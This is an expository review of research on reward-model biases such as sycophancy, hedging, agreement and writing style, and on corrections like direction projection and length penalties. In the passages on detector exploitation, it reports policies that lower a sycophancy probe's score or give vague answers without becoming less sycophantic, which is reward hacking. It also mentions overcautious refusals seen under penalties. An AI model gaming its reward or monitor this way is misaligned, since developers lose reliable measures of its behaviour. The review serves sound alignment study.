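To find starting weights, the researchers had three language models rank answers using the constitution, then fitted the weights that best predicted each model's rankings. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the weight for sycophancy should be negative. It was negative for GPT-OSS 20B, close to zero for Qwen3 14B and positive for Gemma 3 12B.

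A positive weight means that Gemma tended to rank the more sycophantic of two answers higher when their scores on every other item were the same. This may reflect a preference for sycophancy itself or for something that accompanies it and that the rubric doesn't measure. Either way, training on the fitted reward would encourage sycophancy. All three models had the same constitution, so the written principles alone did not determine what the reward favored. A developer can see this preference in the fitted reward and adjust its weight, whereas in an ordinary reward model it would be hidden among billions of parameters.

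Gaebler and colleagues then made the weight increasingly negative. For each prompt, they selected the candidate with the highest corrected reward and fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. To test the models, they had them rate the same text from 1 to 5 after the user said they liked or disliked it. They trained on poems and mathematical solutions and held out arguments as an unseen type of text.

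Stronger penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models, including on the unseen arguments. At the strongest settings, the gap was smaller than in the existing models used for comparison, though it didn't disappear. A variant that prevented undesirable items from having a positive weight produced similar results.

This is better evidence than the poem comments alone, because the effect carried over to a different kind of text and appeared in explicit ratings, not only in wording. The gap shows only whether the user's opinion affects the rating. A model that gave every text a 3 would have no gap, whether or not 3 was the right rating. The gap also doesn't test whether a model accepts a false factual claim.

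### When training exploits the detector

All these corrections rely on an automatic measure of sycophancy, and training can lead a policy to exploit the measure's errors. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often imply their views rather than state them, and that neutral answers are hard to distinguish from mild endorsements. A policy could therefore lower its measured agreement by giving vaguer answers.

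Mohsin and colleagues had a similar problem. In an early run, the policy drifted toward noncommittal answers averaging under 60 tokens. Because these answers all had similar rewards, GRPO had nothing to reinforce and learning stalled. To fix this, the researchers added the first training stage, gave no reward to answers under 60 words and used a stronger KL penalty. They also needed the agreement penalty. Without it, their combined measure of hedging and agreement rose from 0 to 0.29, because vague answers could still do well on the other components of the reward.

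Grading errors in Gaebler and colleagues' method cause a milder version of the problem. When a developer picks the candidate with the best score, some candidates win because the grader missed their sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues give this as one reason for the remaining gap. Averaging several gradings would cost more and would reduce random errors, but not errors that recur in every grading.

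In *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, a student project at Stanford, Carneiro added a sycophancy probe to the reward during reinforcement learning. The probe measured where the model's internal states lay along a direction associated with sycophancy. This measure fell by more than one standard deviation, but the answers' deference, as scored by an LLM judge, did not change significantly. Carneiro concludes that the policy learned to lower the probe score without becoming less sycophantic. He tested one model on one task and doesn't claim that probes are always a bad addition to the reward.

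Papadatos and Freedman's test was very unlikely to reveal this problem. Best-of-N with 32 candidates can only choose among answers that the unmodified language model writes, and the KL divergence from that model is at most about 2.5. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model and produce answers unlike those the probe was trained on. Gaebler and colleagues also selected from a fixed set of candidates, and they say that the effect of stronger optimization on their reward remains an open question.

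## Removing a bias direction from inside five reward models

Each correction for agreement bias needed its own detector or reward. Fein and colleagues instead applied one procedure to several biases in trained reward models, so their results show how different biases respond to the same correction.

Three of the five reward models come from Skywork. They share a training procedure but start from different language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B). Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. AllenAI-Llama-8B also starts from Llama 3.1 8B, and the fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa. The test questions came from four benchmarks: GSM8K-MC (a multiple-choice version of GSM8K), MMLU (57 academic subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers) and BigBench (a mix of reasoning tasks).

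### Deleting the average difference

To find a direction for hedging, the researchers gave the reward model the same answers in two forms, "The answer is..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". They took the difference between the two average internal states in the final layer and scaled it to unit length to get the direction $p$. They then applied the projection introduced earlier, which replaces each state $h$ with $h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$. The strength $\alpha$ was 1 in every experiment except the one on stated confidence.

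Suppose the internal state has only two numbers, and the score is the first minus the second.

| Answer | State before | Score before | State after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, direct | (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Right, hedged | (1.5, 3) | −1.5 | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| Wrong, hedged | (0.5, 3) | −2.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Wrong, direct | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Before the correction, the direct wrong answer scores higher than the hedged right one. The average state is (1, 3) with hedging and (1, 0) without, so $p$ is (0, 1), and removing it sets the second number to zero. The four answers then score in the right order. Hedging also lowers the first number by 0.5 for the right answer and raises it by 0.5 for the wrong one. The correction removes the general penalty for hedging but keeps these shifts, because they cancel in the average and so are not part of $p$.

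If the scoring layer is linear, a developer can get the same result by editing its weights once, here from (1, −1) to (1, 0). *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits the weights this way, which adds no computation when the model scores answers.

At α = 1, the two averages are equal on the pairs used to compute the direction, so any feature, including agreement, has exactly zero average effect on a linear score there. *LEACE* (2023) proves more generally that when the averages are equal, no linear predictor of the feature can achieve a lower convex loss than one that ignores the internal state. But the feature may still affect individual questions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear predictors may still recover the feature, and that even a linear score may still rank answers by it to some extent. A bias can therefore resist this correction if its effect varies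 from question to question, or if its direction also carries information the reward model needs.

### Hedged answers

Before the correction, all five reward models generally scored the direct version of a wrong answer higher than the hedged version. The one exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, where it scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time. Hedging the right answer also made the models score it below wrong answers more often, which lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

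| Reward model | Accuracy lost by hedging the right answer, before → after removal (points) | Hedged wrong answer preferred to direct one on MMLU, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 37.6 → 48.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 2.9 → 82.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 6.1 → 69.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 28.3 → 80.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 2.4 → 47.1 |

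Removing the direction nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy. It also made the effect of hedging depend on how well the reward model judged the answers to a question. The next table shows how often Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a direct correct answer to a hedged copy of it, before and after removal, split by whether the model ranked the unhedged answers correctly.

| Benchmark | Ranked correctly (%) | Ranked incorrectly (%) |
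|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-MC | 100.0 → 59.9 | 100.0 → 50.8 |
| MMLU | 99.7 → 65.4 | 98.6 → 33.7 |
| PlausibleQA | 98.8 → 74.3 | 87.2 → 23.1 |
| BigBench | 93.1 → 58.6 | 91.4 → 47.3 |

On PlausibleQA, the gap between the two columns grew from 12 points to 51. The internal state evidently contained information about which answers the model could judge, as in the two-number example, but the general penalty for hedging had masked it. On the math problems, the gap grew only from 0 to 9 points.

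After the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B gives the hedged copy a higher score for about a third of the right answers that it ranks correctly on MMLU. A policy trained on these scores would sometimes get a higher reward for hedging an answer it should state plainly.

The researchers used the same phrase, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think...", to find the direction and to test the correction, so the correction might work only on that phrase. To check, they collected 257 cases on RewardBench 2 where removing the direction changed which answer scored highest. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of each answer from 1 to 10. The originally preferred answers averaged 2.40 and the newly preferred ones 3.29. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that the direction covers more than one phrase.

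The bias also appears in more realistic text. For *HARVE*, two New York attorneys wrote or revised answers to questions on law, policy and compliance, and GPT-5-mini removed the caveats from some of them while keeping the length about the same. Of eight reward models, one preferred the careful original in only 21% of pairs and another in 40%. The other six preferred it in 57 to 77%.

### Stated confidence and the strength of removal

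The researchers tested stated confidence much as Leng and colleagues did. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each right answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. They then calculated the rank correlation between that version's confidence level and whether the model had picked the right answer from the options. A high correlation means that the model favors high confidence mainly on questions it gets right.

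| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubled the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half in both Llama-based models. The Llama-based models had the highest correlations before removal, so their confidence directions probably carried useful information as well as bias. Setting α to 1.5 goes past full removal and multiplies the state's component along the direction by −0.5, which reverses the original effect at half its size.

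The correlation averaged over the five models is 0.17 without removal, 0.22 at half strength and 0.16 at full strength, so full removal is slightly worse on average than none. Choosing the right strength for each model requires questions with known answers, and the paper doesn't describe choosing the strength on one set of questions and testing it on another.

### Accuracy elsewhere

Removing the hedging direction changed accuracy on RewardBench 2 by at most 0.6 points in the four newer models and lowered DeBERTa's accuracy from 26.4% to 24.2%. Removing the directions for length, answer position, hedging and confidence together lowered no model's accuracy by more than 1.9 points.

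These figures are more reassuring than the paper's formal test, which only rules out a loss of 5 points or more. Fein and colleagues chose that margin because about 5 points separate the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, so a correction could pass the test even if it dropped the best model almost to fifth place.

Accuracy also measures only which answer scores higher, not by how much. In one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction shrank the average gap between good and bad answers from 20.2 to 5.2. Because the score is linear in the internal state, about three quarters of the gap must have lain along the removed direction. Fein and colleagues regard narrower gaps as consistent with removing spurious correlations, but hedging alone is unlikely to separate good answers from bad ones so strongly. The direction probably also carried a general signal of quality, and enough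 of that signal probably remained elsewhere to preserve the ranking.

The smaller gap matters for training because, in the idealized solution for reinforcement learning, dividing every score difference by four has the same effect as making the KL coefficient four times larger. A developer who left the coefficient unchanged would get a policy closer to the starting model and could mistake the weaker optimization for a benefit of removing the bias. The researchers did not train a policy on any of the corrected scores, and length was the only direction they tested under best-of-N.

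### Agreement with a wrong suggestion

The main agreement test again uses only questions that the reward model gets right by itself. The user suggests either a wrong answer or the right one.

| Reward model | Sided with the user's wrong answer (%) | Chose the right answer when the user suggested it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
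| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |

The second column shows that DeBERTa abandoned the right answer in 40% of cases even when the user suggested it. Some of its original right answers were probably lucky guesses, which any change to the prompt could overturn, so the 63% in the first column overstates its deference to the user. AllenAI-Llama-8B provides much clearer evidence of agreement sycophancy, because it sided with the user's wrong answer 58% of the time but almost never dropped a right answer that the user supported.

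To remove the bias, the researchers took a direction from the difference between answers that repeat the user's suggestion and answers that give another option. On BigBench, wrong agreement fell in all five models, but the results show a trade-off with "helpful agreement", the share of questions on which the reward model chose a wrong answer by itself but the right one once the user suggested it.

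| Reward model | Wrong agreement, before → after (%) | Helpful agreement, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 68.7 → 64.6 | 41.2 → 34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 54.5 → 30.2 | 65.9 → 26.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 36.5 → 16.0 | 57.0 → 16.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 55.4 → 52.4 | 78.0 → 19.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.5 → 17.7 | 35.9 → 16.0 |

A successful removal would cause some loss of helpful agreement. A reward model that ignored the user completely would give the same answers with or without a suggestion, so both kinds of agreement would fall to zero. The loss shows that following the user is useful when the user is more likely than the model to be right, but it doesn't show that agreement is hard to remove.

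After removal, wrong agreement still ranged from 11% to 89% across all models and benchmarks, which is stronger evidence that the bias resists removal. It was highest for AllenAI-Llama-8B on the math problems, where wrong agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7% while helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. Deference to the user should raise both figures. If the paper counts any wrong choice as agreement, the figures after removal look more like nearly random choices among four options, and the removal may have damaged the model's ability to rank the answers.

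### The writing style of particular models

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favor text that resembles the output of a particular language model. For a language model $m$, they measured how predictable it finds an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

Simple or common text is predictable for every model, so they subtracted the median of this value over nine other language models:

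$$\Delta s_m(x, y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

If a 100-byte answer has a log-probability of −60 under model $m$ and the median under the other models is −80, then $\Delta s_m$ is −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, which means the answer is more typical of $m$ than of the other models. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reward over 4,800 answers written by 24 language models. The table shows four of the ten models they used for $m$.

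| Reward model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average size, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.23 | 0.10 |

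A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks, and the largest correlation, 0.37, accounts for about 14%. The correlations remained significant when the researchers changed the normalization or the set of comparison models.

It's less clear that these correlations measure a bias. All five reward models favor text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, which could mean that such text is better. The correlations also pool answers to 2,400 prompts, and Bradley-Terry training doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. If Qwen2.5 predicts text about math unusually well, and the reward models happen to give high scores on math prompts, a correlation appears even if style never affects the choice between two answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues make a similar objection to a rival length correction, which nearly removed the correlation between score and length across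 prompts but not among answers to the same prompt.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank the outputs of their own base model, or its relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do. The table above shows little sign of this. Skywork-Qwen-8B favors text typical of Llama 3.1 8B (0.17) more than text typical of its own base model, Qwen3 8B (0.06).

Fein and colleagues expect no simple fix for the sensitivity to style. They argue that the style signal is mixed with content and can come from several nonlinear sources that change with the prompt, so deleting one direction everywhere "cannot work". They don't report testing this by removing a style direction and measuring the correlations again.

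### Evidence for the two classes

The paper calls the length, hedging and answer position biases "low-complexity" because linear removal works on them, and calls the agreement and style biases "high-complexity". Since these labels only restate the results, the paper also looks for separate evidence in the models' internal states (Appendix C.9).

The test uses a procedure from *Null It Out* (2020). The researcher trains a linear classifier to distinguish two groups of answers using the reward model's internal states, removes the direction the classifier used, and then trains a second classifier. *Null It Out* repeats this many times because one removal often isn't enough. If a single direction holds all the linear information, the second classifier's AUC should fall to about 0.5, which is chance level. The table gives the range over the five reward models.

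| Groups to separate | AUC at first | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Long or short answers | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged or direct answers | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position of the right answer | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Writing style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with wrong or right claims | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

The evidence for hedging is strong. The figures for style, however, look much like those for position, which is in the other class. Both sets start at moderate levels in several models and fall close to chance after one removal, so this test doesn't explain why one bias should be tractable and the other resistant.

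The last row differs from the others because it separates agreement with wrong claims from agreement with right ones, rather than agreement from disagreement. Its low figures suggest that a linear edit to the final layer could not easily target only agreement with wrong claims, which fits the loss of helpful agreement. They don't show that agreement itself lacks a single direction.

Results also differ between models within a class. On the math problems, removing the position directions reduced the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across the four answer positions from 27.7 points to 4.3. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the spread was 7.6 points before and 7.7 after.

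### Corrections beyond one final-layer direction

Other corrections may still work on a bias that resists this method, and the choice of layer may matter. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared the directions for agreeing with right and wrong claims inside language models, using arithmetic and simple facts that the models could answer correctly on their own. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two directions were almost identical (cosine similarity about 0.99). By layer 25 they were nearly at right angles (0.07), and from layer 30 on they partly realigned. Adding the direction for wrong agreement to the internal state changed wrong agreement but had little effect on justified agreement. A correction in the middle layers of a reward model might therefore separate signals that the final layer mixes together, but these experiments did not include reward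 models.

A developer can calculate exactly how an edit in the final layer changes the score, but the effect of an earlier edit is harder to predict because it passes through further nonlinear layers. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) calculated how much each component of two reward models contributed to the score along the scoring weights, then measured the components' actual effect by swapping their activity between two answers. The rank correlation between the calculated contributions and the measured effects was −0.26 in a Skywork model and −0.03 in ArmoRM. Overlapping features also make editing difficult. According to Sun and colleagues, directly suppressing the differences in internal states severely harms performance, so they used a sparse autoencoder to remove format bias.

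Removing several directions at once may also help. *HARVE* takes its directions from pairs in which the reward model preferred the flawed answer, and removes three or four of them together. In its "sycophantic" category, all eight reward models preferred the better answer more often after the removal, with the average rising from 77% to 90% of pairs. But that category includes answers with missing caveats, so part of the gain concerns hedging rather than sycophancy. The pairs also don't test whether the edited models still accept a correct suggestion.

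*BiasReducer* edits the scoring layer for up to four attributes at once, choosing the strength of each edit separately while limiting the loss of accuracy. Before training, two small policies each had a sycophancy rating of 0.06 from Claude Sonnet 5. Training with the original reward model raised the ratings to 0.08 and 0.11, while training with an edited one lowered them to 0.04 and 0.03. Rated quality was the same or slightly better. The ratings don't distinguish flattery from agreement with a false claim, and because the edits covered several attributes, the improvement can't be attributed to the sycophancy edit alone.

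## When correcting one feature makes the model exploit another

Researchers tested several corrections, including those for bold text, jargon and hedging, without training a policy on the corrected score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests can miss a failure that appears only in training. The correction works on the feature it targets, but the policy shifts toward another feature that the reward model also favors. The paper calls this bias substitution and demonstrates it with a correction for length.

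### A length penalty that cost accuracy

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was the score from a Skywork reward model minus a penalty for length:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, so at λ = 8 an answer loses 8 points per 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each λ (0, 4 and 8), with only the random seed differing among the four.

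To measure confidence and factual accuracy together, they asked each policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options, and had it state the probability that its answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers against the reference answers. The last row of the table gives the share of right answers that a policy abandoned when the user asked whether it was sure.

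| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Right answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

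At λ = 8, the changes in the first five rows are statistically significant, but those in MMLU accuracy and sycophancy are not. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy about where they started, so the damage came from the penalty rather than from RLHF in general.

The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase and higher confidence for only 0.04, so the result that Lamparth and colleagues describe as overconfidence is mostly lost accuracy. However, AUC also fell, which shows that stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right.

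The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions per policy, sampling error alone would give a much narrower interval, so the four policies must have differed a lot in accuracy.

There was also little length bias to correct. Training without the penalty added only 12 tokens to the average answer, possibly because the researchers cut answers off at 256 tokens during training. The damage was clear at λ = 8, which made answers shorter than the starting model's. A developer could have removed the extra tokens with λ = 4 and done less damage, possibly none, because the effects on confidence and accuracy at that setting were at or near the edge of statistical significance.

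### How removing one bonus can raise another feature

Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that language models write longer answers when they are uncertain, and reward models often score hedged answers lower. Under a length penalty, dropping a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but" therefore both reduces the penalty and raises the reward model's score.

Their linear model shows how two features can interact in this way even if the penalty only cancels the length bonus. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for each standard deviation of length, confidence and quality, and β = 1. If the features follow bell curves, the optimal policy shifts each feature's average by that feature's bonus, plus the bonus for every other feature multiplied by the correlation between the two. Suppose also the starting model's longer answers tend to be less confident (a correlation of −0.5) and better (+0.5),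 while confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

| Average shift from the starting model | With the length bonus | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 |
| Confidence | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Quality | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 |

Removing the length bonus stops answers from growing longer, but it doubles the shift toward confident answers, even though the confidence bonus is unchanged. The length bonus had limited this shift by favoring long answers, which were more hedged. It had also favored more informative answers, so removing it also lowers quality.

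If longer answers were more confident instead, removing the length bonus would lower confidence. The paper counts any change in an untargeted spurious feature, up or down, as substitution. In the example its proof uses, the untargeted feature falls, so the policy exploits it less than before. Reversing the sign of one correlation makes the feature rise, and the proof still works.

### Five outcomes with the same test score

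Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward.

| Outcome | True quality | Other spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | Unchanged |
| Success with side effects | Rises | Change |
| Substitution | Falls or stays the same | Change |
| Overcorrection | Falls | Unchanged |
| No effect | Stays the same | Unchanged |

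Overcorrection here means that the correction lowers quality, not that it moves a score past neutral. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker version would improve quality, or the feature may carry useful information, in which case no strength of correction would help. A developer can tell these causes apart by training policies with the correction at several strengths.

A score on a fixed test set can't distinguish the five outcomes. In the example above, the correction's effect on each test answer's score doesn't depend on which policy the developer later trains, but the outcome depends on how the features are correlated in the starting model's own answers. The next table uses the same reward model and correction with different starting models, and every correlation is either zero or 0.5 in magnitude.

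| The starting model's longer answers are... | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, equally confident | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| Worse, less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| Better, less confident | +0.5 | −0.5 | Substitution |
| Better, equally confident | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| Equally good, equally confident | 0 | 0 | No effect |

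All five cases produce identical results on the fixed test set. Lamparth and colleagues prove this for the first four, and the proof holds even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. Adding questions or measuring more features of the same answers doesn't help, because neither shows which answers the policy will write. The result applies to benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench.

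The proof shows that fixed tests can fail, but they can still be informative. In an experiment the paper cites, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise, then optimized policies against them. The rank correlation between a reward model's RewardBench accuracy and its policy's performance was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. Fixed tests can also catch side effects in the reward model itself. For instance, Zhang and colleagues used counterfactual pairs and found that OffsetBias had a stronger preference for lists than the model it came from.

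A developer who knows β can estimate what the optimized policy would write, without training it, by weighting each test answer from the starting model by $e^{r/\beta}$. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy favors answers the starting model rarely produces, which is more likely under strong optimization.

The outcome can also depend on the data used to build the correction. According to Zhao and colleagues, whom the paper cites, the score of an uncorrected reward model stops rising with length after roughly 100 tokens. A penalty estimated from very short answers would then be too large for long ones, and one estimated from long answers would be close to zero. In a simulation with a similar curved relationship, Lamparth and colleagues changed the outcome from harmful substitution to success with side effects by shifting only the average value of the targeted feature in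 the data used to build the correction.

### Testing the policy instead

The paper's second theorem is that measuring the two policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by changes in quality and in other features. Measuring those changes is harder, because the developer needs a measure of quality independent of the reward and a list of features to track. A clean result shows only that none of the listed features changed on average.

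Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, either under best-of-N or after a short run of reinforcement learning, with two or more starting models from different families. They also ask developers to report the spread of scores before and after the correction, because a smaller spread weakens optimization and can't be detected from ranking accuracy.

They ran part of this test on two published length corrections, using the same five reward models as Fein and colleagues. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked one, with and without the correction.

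*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) corrects for length by subtracting the estimated trend of the score with length. On AlpacaEval prompts, this reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Checking only the overall correlation would have made the correction look successful.

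The table shows the length-adjusted win rate of answers selected with each correction against answers selected without it. A win rate above 50% means the correction helped.

| Reward model | Projection (%) | Subtracted trend (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 46.2 | 48.7 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.5 | 50.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 51.7 | 48.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.8 | 51.2 |

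Neither correction worked for every reward model, and both made AllenAI-Llama-8B worse. Subtracting the trend also lowered the accuracy of that model's choices on GSM8K from 71.5% to 67.9%. These results could reflect either overcorrection or substitution, and we can't tell which because the researchers did not track any other spurious feature in the selected answers.

The projection's better results need an independent check. It is Fein and colleagues' own method, and Fein, Lamparth and Kochenderfer worked on both papers. Fein and colleagues also ran the rival method at a single setting, without tuning it for each reward model. Huang and colleagues implemented it the same way but left room for users to adjust it.

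### What 30 papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to certify that its correction succeeded. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of them comes from the best-of-N tests above. Twelve measured a policy and found an improvement, but did not report how a stated set of other spurious features changed. The remaining 13 did not measure the policy's true quality.

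According to the survey, none of the works measured the trained policy's confidence, the feature a length penalty seems most likely to change. The existing evidence of harm is also strongest for length corrections. For example, Bu and colleagues found that balancing answer lengths in the training data more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. This looks like overcorrection, but it could also be substitution, since nobody tracked the other features.

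A correction can fail this standard and still work, and many of the 30 may have worked as intended. But measuring only the targeted feature and overall quality doesn't show whether the model began exploiting another feature. For the same reason, the survey includes no correction for format or sycophancy that was clearly shown to leave the other features unchanged.

### Shorter answers that take the user's side

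A length penalty could also affect sycophancy if agreeing takes fewer words than disagreeing. Lamparth and colleagues looked for such a link in 14,375 existing answers that eight language models gave to posts from r/AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be at fault, and an LLM judge had labeled whether each answer endorsed what the poster did.

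Answers that endorsed the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after controlling for the model and the post. That is roughly 30 tokens, close to the 34 that the strongest penalty removed in the training experiment. One plausible reason is that telling people they were wrong takes more explanation and tact.

The link between sycophancy and answer length depends on how one measures sycophancy. The researchers also used a separate prompt to collect a one-word verdict from each model on each post. When a model's verdict cleared the poster, its answer was only 15 characters shorter, and the interval for that difference includes zero. The two measures agreed on 72.1% of answers. The verdict may be less relevant here because it doesn't describe the answer whose length was measured, but the discrepancy shows that sycophancy can't be treated as one quantity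 with one relationship to length.

Other studies that the paper cites found conflicting relationships between length and sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to sound warmer made them more sycophantic and shortened their answers from 877 to 734 characters. But Beigi and colleagues found that a policy trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward long answers also became more sycophantic. A length penalty might therefore increase sycophancy in one model and reduce it in another.

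The GRPO experiment doesn't settle this because it tested whether policies abandoned a correct answer under pressure, not whether they endorsed someone's behavior in a quarrel. The r/AITA data are observational, so they don't show what happens when training shortens an answer.

### Other explanations for the accuracy loss

The training evidence comes from one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. The researchers corrected only for length in training, so we don't know whether correcting for bold text or agreement would cause substitution. They did not measure formatting, politeness or hedging in ordinary answers, so the policy may have changed in ways the results don't show.

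The experiment doesn't establish that the reward model's bias toward confidence caused the change either. Lamparth and colleagues infer this from earlier findings that reward models favor high stated confidence and penalize hedging. They suggest testing it by regressing reward on stated confidence among answers to the same prompt, controlling for length, but they did not run this regression.

Refusals are another possible cause. A policy under pressure to be brief might decline to answer more often, and every refusal would count as a wrong answer on TriviaQA. The researchers did not measure refusals. They consider this explanation unlikely, partly because the grader compared answers with reference answers, but that comparison would also mark a refusal as wrong. It remains a realistic possibility because Miao and colleagues saw overcautious refusals late in training when they tested the same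 form of penalty with PPO on three other models. If the same thing happened here, the penalty would still have harmed the policy, but by making it refuse more often rather than make more confident errors.

The steady MMLU score is evidence against a general loss of ability. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the answers users would read, since MMLU requires only a single letter.

Experiments with length penalties in other settings found milder side effects. In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Luc Feron and a coauthor trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B with GRPO on math problems while penalizing long reasoning. On MMLU questions that included a hint, the models' written reasoning became more faithful, meaning that it better reflected what led to the answer. This runs against what they call a natural worry, that such a penalty gives models a reason to omit information. They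 also found some laziness and shortcuts, but did not consider them too concerning. The penalty applied to reasoning on math problems rather than to ordinary answers scored by a reward model for general chat, so this is not a replication.

The form of the penalty may also matter. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proposes GR³, which rescales the reward according to length instead of subtracting a fixed amount, and reports shorter answers without weaker task performance. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Subtracting a penalty gives a short wrong answer a higher reward than a long wrong one, so the policy can increase its reward by making wrong answers shorter. Rescaling leaves both at 0, so only right answers benefit from being short. This gives the policy less incentive to give up on hard questions. Tests of task performance can't show whether the policy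 also avoids a shift toward confidence or flattery.
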